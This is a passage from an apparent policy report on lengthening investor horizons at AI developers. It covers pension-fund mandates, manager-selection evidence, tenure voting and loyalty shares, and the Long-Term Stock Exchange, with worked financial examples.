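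A contract could also reward caution with a pause clause. If the developer delayed a model for safety reasons, its revenue deadlines would move back by the length of the delay, and it could postpone some minimum payments. Postponing half a year's payments on an $11 billion-a-year contract by six months would cost the cloud company about $250 million in interest at 9%, which is small beside a $60 billion stake. A developer with too few customers might claim a safety delay to put off its bills, so an outside evaluator whom neither company can dismiss should have to confirm the reason.

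## Making fund managers follow their clients' long mandates

Some sovereign funds buy shares in AI developers directly, but most pension funds hire an asset manager to invest for them. Their contract, called a mandate, sets out how the manager should invest and how the client will judge the results. A pension fund with a forty-year horizon can hire a capable manager under an ordinary mandate and still end up as a shareholder that looks only a year or two ahead.

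### Where the horizon shortens

A pension fund's trustees decide how much of their savers' money to put into shares, usually with advice from an investment consultant, and then look for a manager. *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2023) describes how US funds select one. Managers answer a long questionnaire, the trustees and consultant cut the list to two to five, and the finalists give presentations. The chosen manager buys the shares and deals with the companies.

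Trustees typically see the manager's returns every quarter. They have to explain themselves if they keep a manager who is behind and the losses continue, but few people notice if they sack one who later recovers, because the fund no longer reports that manager's results. Hiring a consultant gives trustees someone to share the blame with, and Goyal and colleagues list protection from "headline risk" among the services consultants provide.

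Managers have their own reason to fear a bad year, because their fees usually depend on how much money they manage. A firm that charges 0.4% a year on $10 billion earns $40 million. If it beats the market by two percentage points, it has an extra $200 million to manage and earns another $0.8 million a year. If a bad year drives away clients with a quarter of the money, it loses $10 million a year. The firm therefore cares much more about keeping its clients than about earning them a little more.

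Most mandates also name a benchmark, a share index that the manager should beat. This makes it risky for the manager not to own a popular company. Suppose an AI developer makes up 4% of the index and its share price rises by half. A manager who owns none of it, perhaps because its security looks weak, falls about two percentage points behind the index. Clients may have left by year three, even if the weak security leads to a theft in year eight.

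### How long it takes to recognise a good manager

Trustees could ignore short-term results if they knew which managers were good, but they can learn this from returns only very slowly. Suppose a good manager beats the benchmark by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The manager's information ratio (IR) is the average divided by the standard deviation, or 0.5.

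Over T years, good and bad luck partly cancel out, and the typical error in the average shrinks from 4 points to 4/√T. Dividing the average outperformance by that error gives the usual measure of confidence that the manager has skill:

**t = IR × √T**

Statisticians often ask for a t-statistic of about 2, which a manager with no skill would reach only about 2% of the time. A manager with an information ratio of 0.5 would need 16 years to reach that level, but reviews commonly cover about three years.

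| Length of record | Expected t | Chance that this good manager is behind the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.25 | 40% |
| One year | 0.5 | 31% |
| Three years | 0.87 | 19% |
| Five years | 1.12 | 13% |
| Sixteen years | 2 | 2% |

After 16 years, the good manager still has only an even chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2, because luck can raise or lower the actual record. Measuring returns more often, such as monthly instead of yearly, adds almost no evidence of skill over the same period.

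Sacking managers who are behind after three years does some good. Suppose 20 of every 100 managers are as good as this one and the other 80 have no skill. If trustees sack everyone who is behind, they lose about 4 good managers and 40 unskilled ones. Replacing them from a similar pool brings the number of good managers to about 25 out of 100, which raises the fund's return by 0.1 percentage points a year. But if moving money to a new manager costs 1% of the amount moved, the fund needs more than four years to recover the cost, and the next review is only three years away.

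The threat of dismissal also changes how managers invest. Suppose trustees sack any manager who falls more than five points behind the benchmark over three years. The good manager has about a 6% chance of being sacked. Putting half the money into the benchmark's shares cuts that chance to 1%, but also halves the clients' expected gain over the benchmark. Reuters' *Among active managers patience is the principal virtue* calls this "closet indexing" and attributes it to managers' worries about their careers.

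### What happens when pension funds hire and fire

Amit Goyal and Sunil Wahal studied 3,400 US pension plans and similar investors in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* (2008). These investors tended to hire managers who had recently done very well, but the managers did not beat their benchmarks after being hired. Goyal and Wahal also found that investors who replaced a manager would have done equally well by keeping the old one.

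An earlier draft covered 8,204 hirings and 910 firings between 1994 and 2003. According to Steve LeCompte's summary, excess returns for managers of US shares fell from 12.0% before investors hired them to 0.7% afterwards.

Stewart and three colleagues examined 7,000 institutional managers from 1985 to 2000 and found that switching managers cost clients money. Managers with the best returns in the previous year attracted almost twice as much new money as those with the worst, then did worse than them by 1.9 percentage points a year over three years. The researchers estimated the total cost at $20 billion a year, according to Institutional Investor's *The Futility of the Chase*.

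The newer study by Goyal and colleagues covers 5,245 hiring decisions by US investors between 2002 and 2017, and compares the managers they hired with others they could have hired for the same job. Over the three years after each decision, the chosen managers earned 0.93% less in total than the rest. Public pension funds accounted for the whole shortfall, and other investors did about as well as if they had chosen at random.

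A manager with a personal connection to the pension fund was also 18% more likely to be hired, while moving from the bottom quarter of past performance to the top raised the chance by 29%. The connected managers performed no better afterwards. Consultants don't seem to solve the problem either, since a study Larry Swedroe cites found no evidence that their recommendations add value.

Pension funds often dismiss managers on evidence that predicts little, so a manager has good reason to avoid any investment that might look bad for three years. However, these findings do not show that pension funds make companies neglect safety.

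### Why managers sell when waiting would pay most

Clients can also shorten a manager's horizon by withdrawing money after a loss. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, modelled managers who know what an asset is worth but whose clients see only past returns. The clients cannot tell whether a loss came from bad luck or poor judgement, so they rationally trust the manager less and take some money out.

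In their numerical example, with the amounts scaled up, a million shares are each worth $100, but pessimistic traders have pushed the price down to $90. Managers with $20 million buy about 222,000 shares. The pessimism then deepens and the price falls to $76.36. The managers lose $3 million, and their clients withdraw another $0.6 million. The managers now have to sell about 8,000 shares, although each share is certain to return to $100.

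Here the clients withdraw only 20 cents for every dollar lost. If they withdrew $2, the managers would have to sell everything and the price would fall to $60.

Fund managers who expect clients to withdraw money when prices fall will invest less from the start, or sell early to avoid larger withdrawals later. An AI developer's shares could fall after it delays a model to fix a safety problem. A manager who thinks the delay will pay off in five years would like to buy more, but may have to sell if clients leave. The company's directors would then see the price fall and conclude that investors dislike caution.

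The model assumes that the manager is certainly right. Real managers make mistakes, and being able to withdraw protects clients from those mistakes. Shleifer and Vishny think this is why few funds lock clients in for long.

### The Kay Review and what followed

In 2011 the UK government asked the economist John Kay to examine whether the stock market was making British companies short-sighted. *UK Equity Markets and Long-term Decision Making* (Kay 2012) concluded that it was, and blamed a loss of trust and poor incentives throughout the chain from saver to company. Kay argued that beating other managers is a zero-sum game, so managers can help savers as a whole only by improving the companies they own.

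Kay explained the mechanism in his launch speech, *Kay Review of UK Equity Markets and Long-Term Decision Making* (2012), by comparing how long the effects of a company's decision take to become clear with the period over which clients judge a manager. Managers do well by understanding the company if clients judge them over a period long enough for the effects to become clear, but managers judged sooner do better by guessing what other managers will think of it. The effects of the imaginary developer's security measure take eight years to appear, so a three-year review rewards managers for guessing.

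Kay's main example was ICI, once Britain's leading industrial company. ICI lost money on medicines for two decades before they became its main source of profit. In the 1990s it adopted the aim of maximising shareholder value, floated the drugs business and began buying and selling others. Its shares rose for a while, then fell for five years, and a Dutch company bought it in 2007. Shareholders had supported the changes at first, so Kay wanted better conversations between investors and companies, not just more of them. But he chose the example knowing how it ended, and it can't show how often pressure to maximise shareholder value does harm.

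Kay's 17 recommendations included giving fund managers long-term bonuses as a stake in the fund, which they would keep until they no longer ran it. He also recommended ending compulsory quarterly reporting by companies.

The UK government's *Building a Culture of Long-Term Equity Investment* (2014) describes what happened next. Regulators revised the Stewardship Code, which sets out how investors should oversee companies, and almost 300 organisations had signed it by then. Large investors set up a forum to approach companies together. The government removed the requirement for companies to report quarterly from UK law. The Law Commission, which reviews English law, concluded that pension trustees must consider anything that could materially affect an investment's returns, including over the long term. Trustees can therefore ask about a developer's accident risk without neglecting their duty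 to savers.

These changes mostly concern disclosure, legal duties and good practice, and none requires a pension fund to judge its manager over ten years. The market was still not working well in 2017, when the UK's financial regulator found that the asset managers it sampled had average profit margins of 36% and competed little on price. The regulator proposed regulating investment consultants, according to Clifford Chance's *The UK FCA Publishes Final Report on Asset Management Market Study* (2017).

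### Terms that could lengthen a mandate

A pension fund doesn't have to wait for a regulator, because it can write better terms itself.

**Longer contracts.** A fund could appoint a manager for ten years and keep the right to leave early only for stated reasons, such as fraud, a change of strategy or the people it hired leaving. Shleifer and Vishny mention hedge funds that lock clients in for one to three years. Hedge funds that restrict withdrawals have tended to recover faster after a bad year, though their returns also vary more. But a client may be stuck with a poor manager. If an unskilled manager charges 0.5% a year on $1 billion and an index fund would charge 0.05%, the client pays an extra $45 million in fees over ten years. Letting the client withdraw a fifth of the money each year would limit that cost and still spare the manager a sudden rush of selling.

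**Performance fees can be based on several years of returns.** Suppose a manager of $1 billion receives 10% of any outperformance. With a yearly fee, a manager who is 10 points ahead one year and 10 behind the next earns $10 million, although the client has gained nothing relative to the benchmark. If the fee were based on the five-year average and the other three years matched the benchmark, the manager would earn nothing.

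Five-year fees also reward luck less. With the same 4-point variation as before, a manager with no skill would earn an average of $1.6 million a year from yearly fees and $0.7 million from five-year fees. The good manager would earn $2.8 million from yearly fees and $2.1 million from five-year fees. The good manager would therefore earn about three times as much as the unskilled one under five-year fees, compared with less than twice as much under yearly fees. Good managers would still earn less than they would from yearly fees, so they may ask for a higher percentage.

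**Less trading.** In *Patient Capital Outperformance* (2015), Cremers and Pareek sorted US mutual funds from 1990 to 2013 by how long they held shares and how far their holdings differed from the benchmark. Funds in the top fifth on both measures typically held shares for more than two years, and at least 90% of their holdings differed from the benchmark. These funds beat the market by 2.05% a year after costs and adjustment for common types of risk. The fifth of funds with the shortest holding periods trailed by 1.44%.

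Patience alone didn't help, because many of the funds that rarely traded were closet index funds. A mandate that only limits trading could therefore produce more closet index funds. Cremers and Pareek also found that a preference for safer, more profitable companies could explain the patient funds' success, so they may have succeeded by following a simple rule anyone could copy. The detection problem also remains, since even after 24 years, the result for a whole group of funds had a t-statistic of only 1.95.

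Trustees could replace the quarterly table of returns with a yearly account of how each large holding is doing as a business. Before buying shares in an AI developer, the manager would write down what should happen if the decision is right, for example that outside auditors will find fewer serious security flaws each year. The prediction should come first because managers can always find a flattering story afterwards. Trustees could check it long before the share price showed whether the decision was right, though this would require information that developers may not publish.

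**Investing in-house.** A large pension fund can employ its own managers, who then don't have to fear losing the client. Like a sovereign fund, it also has to judge them over several years. *Scale Economies Bargaining Power and Investment Performance* (2023) cites CalSTRS, a Californian pension fund with about $315 billion in 2022, which said in-house management was instrumental to its cost savings. A team that costs $10 million a year would take only 0.003% of a fund that size, but 1% of a $1 billion fund.

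Researchers have measured the returns of patient funds, but none of the studies here tested whether a longer mandate made a company safer. The closest evidence of an effect inside companies comes from Ghaly, Dang and Stathopoulos, who found that companies with longer-term institutional owners hired closer to the number of staff their business seemed to need, with less overstaffing and understaffing. That suggests closer supervision, but investors can see staffing much more easily than the quality of a developer's safety tests.

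### Index funds after a developer lists

An index fund buys shares in every company in an index and keeps them for as long as the company stays in the index. Once an AI developer joins a major index, millions of savers own part of it without anyone deciding that it is a good investment.

Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, on 21 December 2026. New companies once waited months to join, but MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) explains that they now wait only 15 trading days. The S&P 500 is slower. Terzo (2026) reports in *He Wants Anthropic in His S&P 500 401(k)* that one of its rules could keep Anthropic out for at least 12 months.

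More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion follow the Nasdaq-100. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) puts their expected purchases of Anthropic stock at about $6 billion. Parekh's *AI: Feeding the Geese Again* (2026) reports that JPMorgan expects more than $12 billion. At the closing price on 3 December, those sums would buy shares carrying between 0.3% and 0.6% of Anthropic's general vote. Index funds will own more as the company enters other indexes.

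Index funds are ideal patient shareholders in one respect. Anthropic's shares rose by nearly 50% in the six trading days to 3 December, and a similar fall after a safety delay would not make an index fund's manager sell. The fund sells only if its savers withdraw money or the company leaves the index. But Parekh points out that these funds have to buy whatever they think of the price, so they pay as much for a reckless developer as for a careful one.

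Index managers have little reason to look more closely later, because their low fees give them almost none of the gain from better oversight, as the universal-owner example showed. A manager who did all the work would also gain no advantage over rival funds, which hold the same shares and would rise as much.

A pension fund that wants its index fund manager to scrutinize AI developers would have to pay for that work directly. Longer contracts and lower turnover can't bring it about, since an index fund already holds its shares indefinitely. An extra fee of 0.01% on $100 billion would provide $10 million a year for specialists who could question developers about security and testing, and advise on votes. Other investors would benefit without paying, so large pension funds would probably have to agree to share the cost.

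## Giving long-term shareholders extra votes or shares

Longer mandates change fund managers' incentives, and companies can also directly reward shareholders who keep their shares for a minimum period. Some use tenure voting, which gives long-held shares extra votes. Others issue loyalty shares, which offer a higher dividend, free shares or warrants (rights to buy new shares at a set price).

Bolton and Samama (2012) argue in *L-Shares* that a company should reward shareholders for keeping their shares, because long-term investors who supervise its managers do so at their own expense and every shareholder benefits.

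### How a shareholder earns extra votes

To reward long-term shareholders, a company first has to know who owns each share and for how long. Most investors hold shares through banks and brokers, whose records the company doesn't see. *Loyalty Voting Structures* (Becht, 2024) explains that in Europe the holding period therefore starts only when shareholders put their own names on the company's register. French companies usually double the votes after two years, but the drinks company Pernod Ricard requires ten.

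Shareholders lose the extra votes when they sell, or when they move their shares from the register back to an ordinary brokerage account. The buyer starts with one vote per share. At Pernod Ricard, shares that pass to a spouse or heir keep their double votes, which suits founding families.

A holder's voting power depends on how many other shareholders also qualify:

**Share of votes = m × s ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × L)**

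Here s is the fraction of the company's shares that the holder owns, m is the number of votes each long-held share carries, and L is the fraction of all shares that carry the extra votes. Suppose a founder owns 20 of a company's 100 shares and each long-held share carries two votes.

| Who has registered for long enough | Founder's votes | All votes | Founder's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the founder | 40 | 120 | 33.3% |
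| The founder and holders of 30 other shares | 40 | 150 | 26.7% |
| Everyone | 40 | 200 | 20% |
| Only the holders of 30 other shares | 20 | 130 | 15.4% |

In France, shareholders need a two-thirds majority to change a company's articles, its basic rules. If only the founder has double votes, they could therefore block any change, including the removal of the double votes, unless every other shareholder voted for the change.

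If long-held shares carried ten votes each, the same founder would cast 200 of 280 votes, or 71%. A founder would need just over 9% of the shares to hold half the votes, as with a separate class of ten-vote founder shares.

### Paying shareholders to stay

The cosmetics company L'Oréal pays a 10% higher dividend on shares that have been registered in the same owner's name for at least two years. No shareholder can earn it on more than 0.5% of the company's capital, so the largest owners gain little. The industrial gas company Air Liquide gives long-term shareholders both a higher dividend and free shares. When the insurer Standard Life listed, it promised one free share for every 20 that investors kept for a set period.

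Bolton and Samama prefer warrants. In their main example, every shareholder can earn one warrant per share by holding for three years, and anyone who sells earlier loses it. Those who qualify then have another three years to buy a new share at a set price. The tyre company Michelin tried a version in 1991 after cutting its dividend. It gave one warrant for every ten shares. The purchase price was 200 francs when the shares traded at about 115, so the warrants would pay off only if the share price rose by about 74% within four years.

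Shareholders who leave help pay for the reward to those who stay. In an example from the Sovereign Wealth Fund Research Initiative, shares cost $100, and holders of 10% of the shares stay and receive a warrant worth $2 per share. Issuing the warrants costs 20 cents per share across the whole company, so loyal holders gain a net $1.80 per share and the others lose 20 cents. If everyone stayed, the cost would rise to $2 per share and cancel the reward.

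Warrants gain value when the share price becomes more volatile. Bolton and Samama count this as a strength because it gives investors a stronger reason to stay in turbulent times, but for an AI developer it is a flaw because it also rewards gambling. Suppose a careful plan would raise a $100 share to $110 for certain, while a reckless one has an even chance of taking it to $160 or $50. An ordinary shareholder should prefer the careful plan, because the reckless one is worth only $105 on average. Someone who holds one share and a warrant to buy another at $100 would have $120 under the careful plan and an average of $135 under the reckless one. At Michelin's ratio of one warrant to ten shares, the careful plan would still be worth more, at $111 per share compared with $108.

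Bolton and Samama also suggest lowering the purchase price if the shares fall during the waiting period. A lower price would partly compensate loyal shareholders for a disaster, so a developer that wants them to worry about disasters should fix the price at the start. Free shares avoid both problems, because they lose value along with the holder's other shares.

### The rules in France, Italy and the United States

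French companies could already choose to give long-term shareholders double voting rights. The Florange law of March 2014 made these rights automatic at listed companies for shares registered to the same holder for two years, unless shareholders rejected them by a two-thirds vote. Companies already listed had until 31 March 2016 to opt out.

Since 2014, Italy has let listed companies choose whether to give double votes to shareholders who have held their shares for 24 months without a break, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Game of Votes* (2025). Some companies adopted double votes to support growth and others to protect long-established control. Becht says Italy acted to stop companies from moving to the Netherlands, where the law allows larger multiples. The drinks group Campari moved there anyway in 2020, and now gives shareholders more votes the longer they hold their shares. In 2023,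 Italian lawmakers sought to raise Italy's limit from two votes per share to ten.

In the United States, state law is permissive about giving long-term shareholders extra votes, but stock exchanges restrict the practice. *Will Tenure Voting Give Corporate Managers Lifetime Tenure?* (Edelman, Jiang and Thomas, 2018) traces the Delaware cases. In 1996 the state's supreme court upheld a plan by the manufacturer Milacron that gave every existing share ten votes. A share dropped to one vote when its owner sold it and regained ten after the buyer had held it for 36 months.

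The New York Stock Exchange forbids listed companies from reducing existing shareholders' voting rights unequally, and its rules list "time phased voting plans" as an example. Nasdaq has a similar rule. Most commentators conclude that a company can adopt tenure voting only when it goes public. A few lawyers argue that a plan open to every shareholder on equal terms doesn't break the rule, but Edelman and colleagues knew of no listed company that had tested this. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a newer US exchange, originally planned to require tenure voting.

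### Why patient institutions rarely get the votes

Becht shows that index funds usually lose voting power under tenure voting because most of them can't register their shares. If they could, they should be among the main winners.

The French state owned 23.6% of the shares in the energy company Engie from 2020 to 2022 and held about 33% of the votes. The asset manager BlackRock owned about 4.4% of the shares throughout but had only about 3.4% of the votes. BlackRock had clearly held most of its shares for more than two years, so it probably didn't receive extra votes because it had not registered the shares.

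US records are less open, but Becht was able to check one company, the food maker J.M. Smucker. On certain matters, it gives ten votes to each share that the same owner has held for four years. At its 2020 meeting, shareholders cast about 201 million votes on one such matter. If the Smucker family voted its entire 4% stake with ten votes per share, it cast about 45 million of them. The other 156 million could have come from at most 15.6 million ten-vote shares. Vanguard and BlackRock, two of the largest index-fund managers, together owned 22.6 million shares and had held more than 19 million every year since 2017. If they voted all their long-held shares, they can't have received ten votes on each.

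US companies have trouble identifying their shareholders because one firm, Cede & Co., is the registered owner of most US stock on behalf of brokers and their clients. Companies with tenure voting commonly give these shares the lower number of votes unless the owner proves how long they have held them.

This helps explain why some very patient investors oppose tenure voting. BlackRock and the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund have consistently voted against it in Italy, Belgium and Spain.

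### What the Florange law changed

Becht, Kamisarenka and Pajuste (2020), in *Loyalty Shares with Tenure Voting*, used the French law as an experiment. Of 104 large listed companies, 45 had one vote per share before the law. Shareholders at 31 of these voted to keep it, with an average of 97% of votes cast in favour. The other 14 switched to double votes, seven after a failed attempt to opt out and seven without a vote.

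The French state was the largest shareholder at most of the companies that switched. It had lacked the two-thirds majority needed to introduce double votes, but under the new law it needed only one-third to keep them. At the carmaker Renault, it bought another €1.23 billion of shares to block the board's attempt to opt out. At state-controlled companies, the average gap between the state's share of the votes and its share of the company grew from 0.7 to 5.7 percentage points.

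Becht and colleagues found no sign that shareholders became more patient. They estimated holding periods from how often shares changed hands, and found no significant difference between companies with double votes and those without, before or after the law. At companies where the state was the main shareholder, holding periods became shorter. Trading frequency can miss a change in how long large owners hold their shares, because a few rapid traders account for much of the trading.

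New companies barely responded either. Among 122 French companies that went public in the four years before and after the law, the proportion with tenure voting rose from 50% to 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Families used tenure voting the most throughout.

*The Capital Market Consequences of Tenure-Based Voting Rights* (Bourveau, Brochet and Garel, 2022) found that long-term foreign institutions reduced their holdings in companies where double votes applied by default, while insiders and families increased theirs. The law therefore drove away some of the patient shareholders it was meant to attract. These companies' shares also did worse than those of companies that opted out, and their environmental and social performance declined.

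That decline is relevant to whether tenure voting would make a developer more careful about harm to outsiders, but the law may not have caused it. The companies that kept double votes often had a large owner who could stop the other shareholders from opting out, and Becht and colleagues found that investors already valued such companies less before the law. State ownership could also explain part of the later results.

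Belot, Ginglinger and Starks, in *Encouraging long-term shareholders*, reached a more favourable conclusion from the same law. Share prices fell when companies announced they would opt out, and rose at companies that newly adopted double votes. Belot and colleagues suggest that shareholders welcomed the closer supervision that long-term owners provide. Becht and colleagues doubt that much can be learned from these price movements, because investors could predict most of the votes and the same meeting agendas contained other news.

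None of these studies reports that companies invested more. The clearest effect of the Florange law was to give the French state more votes for the same money.

### The American companies that tried it

In *Long-Term Shareholders and Time-Phased Voting* (2015), Dallas and Barry examined twelve US companies with tenure voting, ten of them family-controlled. Most had adopted it between 1984 and 1987, before the New York Stock Exchange introduced its present rule. Insiders gained power at first, but their control weakened as they gradually sold shares. Institutions did not hold significantly more of the stock, and long-term ownership fell. Six of the companies eventually returned to one vote per share.

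Yet someone who invested in these companies in 1980 would have had more than six times as much money by the end of 2013 as someone who bought the S&P 500. Dallas and Barry do not credit the voting rules for this, and we can't tell from a dozen mostly mature family companies whether the rules helped. Dallas and Barry also suggest that few investors knew about the extra votes, which might be why the votes did so little to make them stay.

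### Whether tenure voting protects bad managers

Critics object that extra votes for long holding make insiders impossible to remove, because insiders hold shares longest. Edelman and colleagues tested this with a simulated contest for control of a company. A rebel shareholder owns 10% of the shares, small investors own another 10%, and institutions differ in how long they hold and whether they follow the advice of ISS, a firm that recommends how to vote.

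When managers owned 20% of the shares and outside long-term institutions owned 40%, managers had a 27% chance of winning if ISS opposed them. Tenure voting raised that to between 40% and 44%, depending on the number of extra votes. Managers who owned only 3% of the shares benefited much less reliably. If long-term institutions held 21% and nearly all of them followed ISS, ten votes per long-held share raised the managers' chance from 4% to 7%. If only about a quarter of those institutions followed ISS, it rose from 13% to 44%.

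Edelman and colleagues see tenure voting as a compromise. It can protect managers who keep at least 20% to 30% of the company, but they lose that protection if they sell. By contrast, founders with a special class of shares can sometimes sell nearly all their stock and stay in charge. Managers who have to keep a large stake also have more to lose from a disaster.

But the simulation gives extra votes to every long-term institution, and Becht's evidence shows that most never receive them. If managers with 20% of the shares were the only holders to qualify for ten votes per share, they would have 71% of the votes and could not be outvoted. In practice, tenure voting can therefore protect insiders much more than it does in the simulation.

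### Keeping insiders from taking all the benefit

**Shares held through brokers should count.** The Long-Term Stock Exchange planned to track how long investors had owned each share without making them register it. Since 2017, Delaware has let companies keep their shareholder lists on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, which could eventually make such tracking easier. Until then, a company could accept a custodian bank's certificate that a fund has owned the company's shares continuously. In the earlier example, the founder's share of the votes would fall from 33% to 27% if institutions with 30% of the shares also qualified.

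A company could copy L'Oréal's dividend cap and **limit extra votes** to the first 1% of the company that each shareholder owns. The founder with 20 shares would then have 21 of the 131 votes, or 16%, and thirty institutions with one share each would have 60 between them. The company would have to count relatives and related companies as one holder, because the founder could otherwise split up the stake to get more votes.

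**The scheme should end on a fixed date.** Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, another law professor, have proposed that special founder shares should expire after a set period unless shareholders renew them. A company could put the same limit on tenure voting. Each share should have one vote on the renewal, or the people with extra votes could use them to renew the scheme.

Holders should also lose their extra votes if they hedge, for the same reason that a holding rule for executives needs a ban on hedging.

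### What it could change at a listed AI developer

At Anthropic, giving patient holders of Class A shares extra votes would only redistribute the 49.9% of the general vote that the founders' Class F share does not control. If Singapore's GIC alone received double votes, its share of the general vote would rise from about 1.2% to about 2.3% at most, and the founders would still win whenever they agreed with each other. The founders would also have to accept the change, and Nasdaq's rule would probably block it.

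Controlling shareholders rarely give up their extra voting power. When a shareholder proposed equal votes at the media company Viacom, Fortune (2016) pointed out that the proposal would fail even if every other shareholder except the controlling owner voted for it.

Tenure voting could matter at Anthropic if the founders were evenly divided or the Class F share no longer existed, because Class A votes would then decide the result. But the founders, who own roughly 21% of the Class A shares, would be among the first to qualify. If nobody else registered, double votes would give them about 35% of the Class A vote, and ten votes per share would give them about 73%. A badly designed scheme could restore the founders' control after most of them had left the company, provided they kept their shares and voted together. Even then, the Long-Term Benefit Trust would pick most of the board.

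OpenAI has more freedom because it has not yet listed. It could count every shareholder's holding period from the day of the listing, as the car-rental company Europcar did in 2015, so that early investors wouldn't begin with extra votes. But because the OpenAI Foundation largely controls who sits on the board, extra votes on ordinary shares would mainly affect other decisions, such as changes to the company's charter.

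A narrower right could achieve more at either company. Smucker's extra votes apply only to certain matters. A developer could similarly give all long-term outside shareholders a veto over weaker safety commitments, as suggested earlier for a sovereign fund. Founders and staff would not vote on this, so a founder majority could not decide the outcome. If outsiders who had held their shares for four years owned 10% of the company, holders of just over 5% could block the change. But long-term shareholders might still vote for faster growth, and the founders would first have to agree to the rule.

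A financial bonus would be easier to offer than extra votes, since it takes no power from the founders. If a developer copied Standard Life and gave one free share for every 20 that investors held for five years, GIC's $15 billion stake would earn another $750 million of stock at the offer price, before allowing for dilution. If holders of half the company's shares qualified, each would gain about 2.4% and everyone else would lose about 2.4%. Investors close to earning the bonus would hesitate to sell after a safety delay, but they would hesitate just as much after learning that the developer had become careless, because the bonus depends only on how long they hold their shares.

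## Listing on the Long-Term Stock Exchange

The Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE) is a US stock exchange for companies that promise to plan far ahead. Eric Ries, an adviser to start-ups, proposed it in his 2011 book *The Lean Startup*. Listed companies must publish policies on matters such as strategy and executive pay. In early December 2026, the exchange announced that it had asked the SEC to approve standards on AI safety as well.

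### The voting rule that never took effect

US exchanges write their own rules, but the SEC has to approve most of them. Ries's company had no exchange of its own in 2018, so it tried to start with a special listing category on the Investors Exchange (IEX). John McCrank of Reuters reported that under the plan, directors would have received more of their pay in shares tied to long periods, and shareholders would have gained votes the longer they held their shares. The SEC's approval order shows that companies would also have had to explain in plain English how a shareholder's voting power could grow and what paperwork it took. That might have helped with the registration problem that keeps index funds from getting their extra votes in Europe.

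SEC staff approved the plan on 29 June 2018, but the SEC suspended the approval the same day for further review. IEX withdrew the plan in August, so the SEC never settled whether an exchange may require tenure voting.

LTSE won approval for its own exchange in May 2019. The next month, it proposed requiring listed companies to develop and publish certain long-term policies, as described in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change To Adopt Rule 14.425* (2019). Trading began in September 2020, according to IR Impact's *The Long-Term Stock Exchange gains first listing commitments* (2021).

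The first two companies, Twilio and Asana, joined on 26 August 2021. Twilio, a cloud software company, was worth $63 billion, and Asana, which makes work management software, was worth about $12 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Silicon Valley Exchange Lists First Two Companies in ESG Push*, 2021). Both kept their listings on the New York Stock Exchange. Asana (2021) disclosed that its chief executive, Dustin Moskovitz, was a minority investor in LTSE, so its decision to join is weak evidence that companies with no stake in the exchange wanted what it offered.

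### What a listed company has to do

LTSE's *Listing Standards* sets out five policies that every listed company needs. They leave a good deal open.

| Policy | What the company must explain | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders | How it considers everyone critical to its long-term success | Whether that includes strangers its products might harm |
| Strategy | How it gives priority to long-term decisions | How many years ahead to look |
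| Pay | How executives' and directors' pay fits its long-term success | Vesting and holding periods |
| Board | How directors engage with its long-term focus, and which committee, if any, oversees it | Whether to have such a committee |
| Investors | How it engages with long-term investors | Who counts as long-term |

An AI developer could use the pay policy to announce the ten-year holding period discussed earlier, or to describe an ordinary four-year vesting schedule as long-term.

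Only the exchange's regulatory staff can decide whether a company's policies meet the standards, according to LTSE's *ABOUT BLADEX*. They can check fairly easily that a policy exists and covers the right subject, but checking that executives follow it is much harder, especially if the policy contains no number or date.

An exchange's most severe penalty for breaking its listing rules is delisting, which does little harm to a company that is also listed elsewhere. Twilio announced on 9 December 2022 that it would voluntarily leave LTSE, and expected to be delisted by 29 December. Its shares continued to trade in New York under the same symbol.

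Listing on LTSE doesn't keep impatient investors away either. LTSE's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that anyone can trade a listed company's shares on other exchanges and that the company must still report its earnings every quarter.

### The record since 2021

Twilio (2022) said it was leaving the exchange because it had committed to making an operating profit from 2023, on a measure that leaves out some costs. It had reviewed its discretionary expenses and decided that the cost of a second listing was "no longer justified". Most finance chiefs in the 2005 survey said they would make cuts of this kind. Twilio may well have been right that the listing brought it too little, but it left after sixteen months to help meet the next year's profit goal, and its five published long-term policies were then no longer a listing obligation.

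ThredUp, which resells used clothes, joined LTSE in 2023. Bladex, a bank that finances trade in Latin America, has also joined. In December 2026 LTSE's website featured both companies and Asana. None of the three trains frontier AI models. Bladex was worth about $2.2 billion in June 2026, compared with roughly $1.5 trillion for Anthropic at its listing. Bladex published the $2.2 billion figure on an investor page that quotes its shares under their New York Stock Exchange symbol.

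Ries hoped LTSE would later list companies with no other listing. Fortune (2021) reported that LTSE would at first accept only companies already listed elsewhere, then add companies going public on two exchanges at once, and eventually those that listed on LTSE alone or first. Five years later, LTSE's *How to List* still offers application forms only for a dual listing and gives an email address for "future primary listing opportunities".

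Like other exchanges, LTSE also earns money from trading in shares that it doesn't list. US exchanges share the revenue from selling combined market data, in proportion to their trades and price quotes. Much of LTSE's recent regulatory work concerns this trading business. LTSE's *Rule Filings* lists eleven rule changes filed between late June and late September 2025. Four concerned payments to encourage trading on the exchange, and none dealt with standards for listed companies. LTSE quotes Bloomberg Intelligence as finding that the exchange had the narrowest average gap between buying and selling prices of any independent exchange in 2025. A narrow gap benefits traders, but it doesn't show whether companies plan further ahead. Neither would trading volume, which would include shares in companies that have never adopted LTSE's policies.

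### The exchange's figures and the independent evidence

LTSE reports that Asana's "long-term investor quality" has risen by 177% since the company joined, and by 139% relative to similar listed companies. ThredUp's is supposedly 132% higher than its peers'. Taken at face value, these effects are very large for a listing that changes neither a company's voting rules nor who may buy its shares.

However, the exchange measures investor quality with its own Long-Term Score, which it calculates partly from proprietary data, so outsiders can't tell what a 177% rise means in years of holding or numbers of shares. Asana had been public for less than a year when it joined LTSE, so few of its public shareholders could have held for long. If longer holding raises the score, it would probably have risen as those shareholders kept their shares.

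Other figures in the case studies deserve even less weight. One case study reports that the cost of winning each new customer was "267% lower" in an advertising campaign for ThredUp, but a cost can't fall by more than 100% without becoming negative. The exchange's profile of Bladex, a bank, lists 6.9 million orders and $322 million of revenue in 2023, but a footnote attributes those figures to ThredUp.

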